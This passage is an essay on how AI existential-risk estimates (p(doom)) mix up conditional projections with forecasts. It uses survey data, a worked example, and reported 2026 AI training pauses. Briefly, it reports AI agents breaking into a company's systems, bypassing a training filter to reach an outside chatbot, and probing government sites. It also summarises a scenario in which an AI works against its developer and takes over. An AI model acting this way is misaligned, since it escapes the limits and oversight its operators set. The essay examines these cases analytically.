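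Ord also wrote that each of his figures could easily be three times too high or too low, which gives a range of about 3 to 30 percent for AI. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a forum writer called MichaelA notes that Ord never defines "unaligned AI" precisely. The term could cover only AI that ignores its operators' wishes, or also AI that faithfully serves a dictator. A treaty against one of these dangers might do little about the other, so how much the estimate allows for a response depends on the definition.

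### Survey questions and p(doom)

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers for the research group AI Impacts. Each participant received one of three questions about the probability of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. The first was about future AI advances causing this outcome, the second added "within the next 100 years", and the third specified "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as the cause. Depending on the question, between 41 and 51 percent of participants gave a probability above 10 percent.

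None of the questions mentions a response. The wording about control comes closest, since it suggests that people tried to control the systems and failed, but it doesn't specify how hard they tried. A participant who expected strict regulation may have answered 2 percent because of it, while another may have ignored regulation, as scientists often do when asked about a technology's effects, and answered 20 percent.

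In the same survey, participants gave a 50 percent chance that machines will outperform humans at every task by 2047, assuming that science continues without disruption. A worldwide ban on training would probably break that assumption. The survey's estimate of whether such machines then cause a catastrophe has no such condition, and newspapers can easily print the two results side by side.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a later survey that did add a condition. It asked the audience at a Harvard University event the first of the three AI Impacts questions, with the word "unimpeded" added in parentheses. Before the event, the audience's average answer was 50.5 percent, while the AI researchers had given an average of 16.2 percent and a median of 5 percent. The gap of 34 percentage points between the averages is not a reliable measure of how much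 people expect a response to reduce the risk, because people who choose to attend an event about AI risk are probably more worried than most researchers. The Harvard survey also came more than two years later and asked people to choose from ranges instead of writing a number. Measuring the effect of the word would require asking the question with and without it in the same group, choosing at random who sees which version.

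Individual estimates usually come with even less explanation. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) repeats a figure of 50 percent for Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton from Wikipedia's list of p(doom) values. The list entry doesn't include an assumption about how people will respond to the risk. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)*, the blogger Scott Alexander puts his own estimate at "probably around 33%" if forced to give one. He adds that humanity is more likely to survive, at least for a while, which sounds like a forecast. Alongside the number, he doesn't say how much of that survival he credits to people's efforts.

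### One person, two true answers

Suppose a researcher thinks AI has a 40 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody responds to the danger, and a 5 percent chance if people do. She thinks there is a 70 percent chance that they will. Her overall estimate is:

0.40 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.155, or 15.5 percent

If a journalist asks for her p(doom), she can truthfully answer 40 percent or 15.5 percent, but only the 15.5 percent is a forecast. Someone who heard both answers could wrongly accuse her of cutting her estimate by more than half, as commentators accused Ferguson of retracting his.

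The overall figure also conceals what she thinks a response would achieve. These three people all have a p(doom) of 15.5 percent:

| | Risk without a response | Risk with a response | Chance of a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 40% | 5% | 70% |
| Fatalist | 16% | 15% | 50% |
| Campaigner | 65% | 10% | 90% |

The fatalist thinks a response would lower the risk by one percentage point, while the campaigner thinks it would lower it by 55. The fatalist therefore has little reason to support a costly treaty, but a government that asked only for their p(doom) would conclude that the two agreed.

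Yudkowsky objects to p(doom) partly for this reason. In posts reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he complains that people trade these numbers like astrological signs, and observes that people with the same number may have very different ideas about how the world works. He wants "action-conditional doom", a separate probability for each thing people might do. The writer who collected his posts suggests giving at least two figures, one for superintelligence built soon "under present conditions using present techniques" and one that takes everything into account.

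A commenter on that post predicted that someone would quote the figure for present techniques and others would mistake it for a forecast of what will actually happen. The commenter also pointed out that nobody will build a superintelligence with exactly today's techniques, so the figure could greatly overstate the danger. The assumption that present techniques will be used might therefore fail even if nobody acts to reduce the risk, because companies change their methods mainly to make better products. A new method could turn out to be safer or more dangerous.

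### AI 2027 and its two endings

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about the development of superhuman AI. A fictional company discovers evidence that its most advanced system is working against it, and a committee has to decide whether to continue. If the company continues, the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. If the company slows down, it replaces the system with one its researchers can understand better, and humanity survives, but a few people hold enormous power.

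Unlike most estimates, *AI 2027* includes both an ending with an adequate response and one without, and the difference clearly depends on whether a committee decides to slow down. But the ending without an adequate response is far more memorable. *the ai doomers are getting doomier* (2025) correctly calls *AI 2027* a "hypothetical scenario", but it describes only how AI models could "extinguish humanity" and leaves out the slowdown. Having two endings doesn't mean each has a 50 percent chance, so a reader who wants a forecast also needs to know how likely the committee is to slow down.

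The AI Futures Project's 2026 forecasts estimate when AI will reach various abilities, assuming that progress is as fast as is technically feasible. Unlike Yudkowsky's condition, this one affects when the danger arrives more than how great it is. If governments or companies slow AI development, the abilities should arrive later than the forecast dates. That delay wouldn't make the forecasts wrong, though they could still be wrong about what was feasible. The word "forecast" makes the assumption harder to remember, as it did when Hausfather used it for the new climate scenarios.

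### Why Report 9 was harder to misread

Report 9 published its estimate of 510,000 deaths alongside dozens of lower figures for other responses, so they were available even to journalists who ignored them. People who state a p(doom) usually give one number in an interview and never write down their estimates for other responses.

Unlike Report 9, these estimates also have no model to rerun. A commenter on *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* described a probability of this kind as a summary of his thoughts, not the output of a computation that anyone could inspect. If people respond to AI and no catastrophe happens, nobody can recalculate Hinton's 50 percent using the actual response. The best substitute is to ask him for a new figure, but by then he will know the outcome, which may affect his answer.

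Vague dates make these projections even easier to misread as failed predictions. Ord's estimate covers a century, only one of the AI Impacts questions has a deadline, and Yudkowsky's article has none, so a calm year can't contradict any of them. Critics may lose patience and choose a deadline themselves. They are especially likely to do this with *AI 2027* because of its title, even though the extinction in its darker ending comes in 2030.

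People also disagree about what "doom" means. Another commenter complained that it can mean an AI takeover, human extinction from any cause, extinction caused by AI, or the loss of everything valuable in the future, which could have quite different probabilities. Rob Bensinger, who asked about 117 people working on AI risk for their views in 2021, used the broadest kind of outcome, a future drastically less valuable than it could have been. One of his two questions asked how likely this was "as a result of humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research". Unusually, this wording makes an inadequate response part of the event being estimated, so the answer is the chance that the response is inadequate and that things then go badly. For the researcher in the example, if technical research were the only response that mattered, the answer would be 0.40 × 0.30, or 12 percent.

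The hardest thing to settle is what counts as a response. In an epidemic, researchers can measure how much people have reduced their contacts. With AI, the response could be a treaty, a law, a pause or a better training method. AI companies already do safety research, so "no response" can't mean that nobody does anything. Ord's version of business as usual, in which resources stay at today's level, is clearer. But even that could mean a fixed sum or a fixed share of growing AI spending. If spending on AI doubles and spending on safety stays the same, safety's share halves.

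### The pauses of 2026

Events in the summer of 2026 called into question the condition that many of these estimates depend on. In July, OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says that the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, a rival, wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

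In September OpenAI paused training again. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026), attributed the pause to an agent that had got past a filter and contacted an outside chatbot during training. The Associated Press instead linked it to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. A few days later, Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because in tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits it had been given.

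Both accounts of the September pause attribute it to what the agents did, and none of these reports mentions anyone's p(doom). Years of warnings may have made the company quicker to stop, but that claim would need separate evidence. A campaigner who credits estimates of catastrophe for the pauses would be making the same unsupported inference as someone who credits RCP8.5 for making solar panels cheap.

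How far the pauses break a condition depends on how the condition is worded. They slightly break the assumption that progress is as fast as is technically feasible. If OpenAI loses two weeks of training, its next milestone should be about two weeks late, or somewhat more if the delay disrupts later work. The AI Futures Project could fairly use the August pause to explain a miss of a month, but not one of three years unless much longer pauses follow.

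The pauses hardly affect Yudkowsky's condition. He called a six-month pause by every AI company inadequate, and these were shorter, voluntary and limited to a few companies. Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, the same week the shelving of Astra became public. If somebody builds a superintelligence next year by similar methods and everyone survives, he can't reasonably claim that the pauses changed the circumstances.

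Ord's estimate already includes a response, so the pauses lower it only if they go beyond the response he expected. His condition can't fail in the way the others can. Nobody can tell whether the pauses affect Hinton's estimate of 50 percent or Alexander's of 33 percent.

The events of 2026 also provide evidence about the danger itself. Suppose the researcher in the example decides after the attack on Hugging Face that AI is more dangerous than she had thought, and raises her figure for no response from 40 to 50 percent. The pauses also persuade her that people will probably act, so she raises the chance of a response from 70 to 85 percent. She leaves the risk with a response at 5 percent:

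0.50 × 0.15 + 0.05 × 0.85 = 0.1175, or about 12 percent

Her p(doom) has fallen from 15.5 percent even though she is more worried about the technology. A reader who saw only the two overall figures would probably think she now considered AI safer.

When Ord returned to his estimates after *The Precipice*, he drew a similar distinction using climate change. Lower emissions reduce the risk itself, and he credits them to people's actions. Evidence that emissions warm the planet less than scientists had feared shows that the risk was lower all along. Someone who revises a p(doom) should explain whether the risk itself changed or only the evidence about it, since only a drop in the risk itself is a reason to credit the people who acted.

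### Have the warnings already failed?

Some critics argue that warnings about AI have often been wrong. In September 2025, The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* said that history is full of predicted catastrophes that never came, "from Malthus's population apocalypse to Y2K". It added that Yudkowsky once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010".

The review quotes only those four words of the original, so a reader can't tell whether he attached a condition. He had the date wrong either way. Machines of the kind he feared had not been invented by 2010, and not because people had banned nanotechnology or learned to control it. If he was assuming that nobody would intervene, that assumption roughly held.

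Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* makes a related complaint. It reports that in the early 2000s Yudkowsky claimed his own team would build a superintelligence "probably around 2008 or 2010". This forecast about technology also failed, but it wasn't a warning, since he hoped at the time to build the system himself.

Both misses are good reasons to distrust Yudkowsky's dates. They are weaker evidence against his 2023 claim, which doesn't say when and concerns a machine nobody has built. The Guardian's reviewer conceded that someone can be "a serial doom-monger, and still be right". But a critic may fairly ask why someone who misjudged the technology twice should be so sure how a future machine will behave.

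Y2K is a less convincing example of a failed warning. In the 1990s, computer experts warned that programs which stored years as two digits would break down on 1 January 2000. Programmers spent years repairing them, and little went wrong. The repairs seem to have prevented the failures, but sceptics can point out that some countries that made far fewer repairs also had few problems. If their computers were similar, the warning exaggerated what would have happened without repairs. Critics of AI warnings don't have such a comparison yet.

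The absence of a catastrophe would also be evidence, but its strength would depend on whether people had responded to the risk. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 1 percent with or without a response. If people respond, the researcher in the example expects no catastrophe with 95 percent probability and the sceptic with 99 percent, so an onlooker would learn almost nothing from that outcome about which of them was right. If nobody responds, the probabilities are 60 and 99 percent, so the same outcome would favour the sceptic by 1.65 to 1. An onlooker who had found both equally believable should then be about 62 percent confident in the sceptic.

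Yudkowsky's claim is much bolder, and so in principle much easier to refute. He called everyone's death "the obvious thing that would happen". If that means a 99 percent chance, and somebody builds a superintelligence with today's techniques and everyone survives, the outcome favours the sceptic by 99 to 1. Until somebody builds one, years without a catastrophe don't count against the claim, because it is only about what happens afterwards. If he is right, nobody will be left to record it. People can therefore only see such warnings fail or remain untested, which makes any list of past doomsday predictions look worse than it should.

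Sceptics' strongest suspicion is that forecasters will make excuses for failed predictions. If AI is very powerful by 2035 and nothing terrible has happened, anyone who once gave a p(doom) of 50 percent could say that the figure had assumed no response, and point to the pauses of 2026 or to some law. If they never stated that condition beforehand, others are entitled to ignore it and should treat the 50 percent as a forecast. People were likewise entitled to ignore Ferguson's later explanation that his 20,000 deaths had depended on protecting care homes. Even a condition stated in advance can be too vague. Unless Yudkowsky and Soares explain now which differences from current techniques would count, they could defend their claim against almost any outcome by insisting that the successful method was not "remotely like" those techniques. Without such limits, these estimates become as hard to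 contradict as critics said unmet pandemic projections were.

### What to write down beforehand

Yudkowsky suggests asking people for "the minimum necessary and sufficient policy" that they think would prevent extinction, instead of asking for their p(doom). The answers would at least show what each person counts as a response. Commenters objected that the question doesn't specify whose policy it means, or whether "prevent" means reducing the risk to 10 percent, 1 percent or zero. One compared it to asking in 1920 for the minimum policy that would stop Germany from invading France for fifty years. Nobody could have guaranteed that, but people could usefully have discussed which policies would make peace more likely.

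Probabilities handle this better, provided that the conditions come with them. The researcher in the example could publish this:

| What the estimate states | Her answer |
|---|---|
| Outcome | AI causes the deaths of at least half of all people |
| Deadline | 31 December 2045 |
| What counts as a response | A binding limit on the computing power used to train AI, in force in the United States and China by 2030 and kept until the deadline |
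| Risk without that response | 40% |
| Risk with that response | 5% |
| Chance of that response | 70% |
| Overall risk | 15.5% |

Her definition of a response is narrow, and she might think a voluntary agreement would also help. She could add a row for it, or include it in the 40 percent and say so. A narrow definition that others can check is more useful than a broad one, because it prevents her from counting a few two-week pauses as the response in 2045. By the table's definition, her condition for a response would also not be met if China and the United States adopted the limit in 2029 and dropped it in 2033.

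Readers can check the 70 percent long before 2045. If 2030 passes without a limit, her overall estimate should rise to 40 percent unless she has learned something else in the meantime. One forecast about a treaty proves little, but if she made many, about laws, pauses and accidents, readers could see whether events she calls 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time. A commenter on Ord's estimates proposed a similar check, because Ord's are too few and too far in the future to test directly.

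Surveys could also ask about the response separately. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed panellists in April and May, asking when they expected human-level AI and what might prevent it from arriving by 2040. If AI Impacts added a similar question to its next survey, and asked for the chance of extinction both with and without a response, readers could tell whether a researcher who answers 5 percent thinks AI is fairly safe or expects people to make it so.
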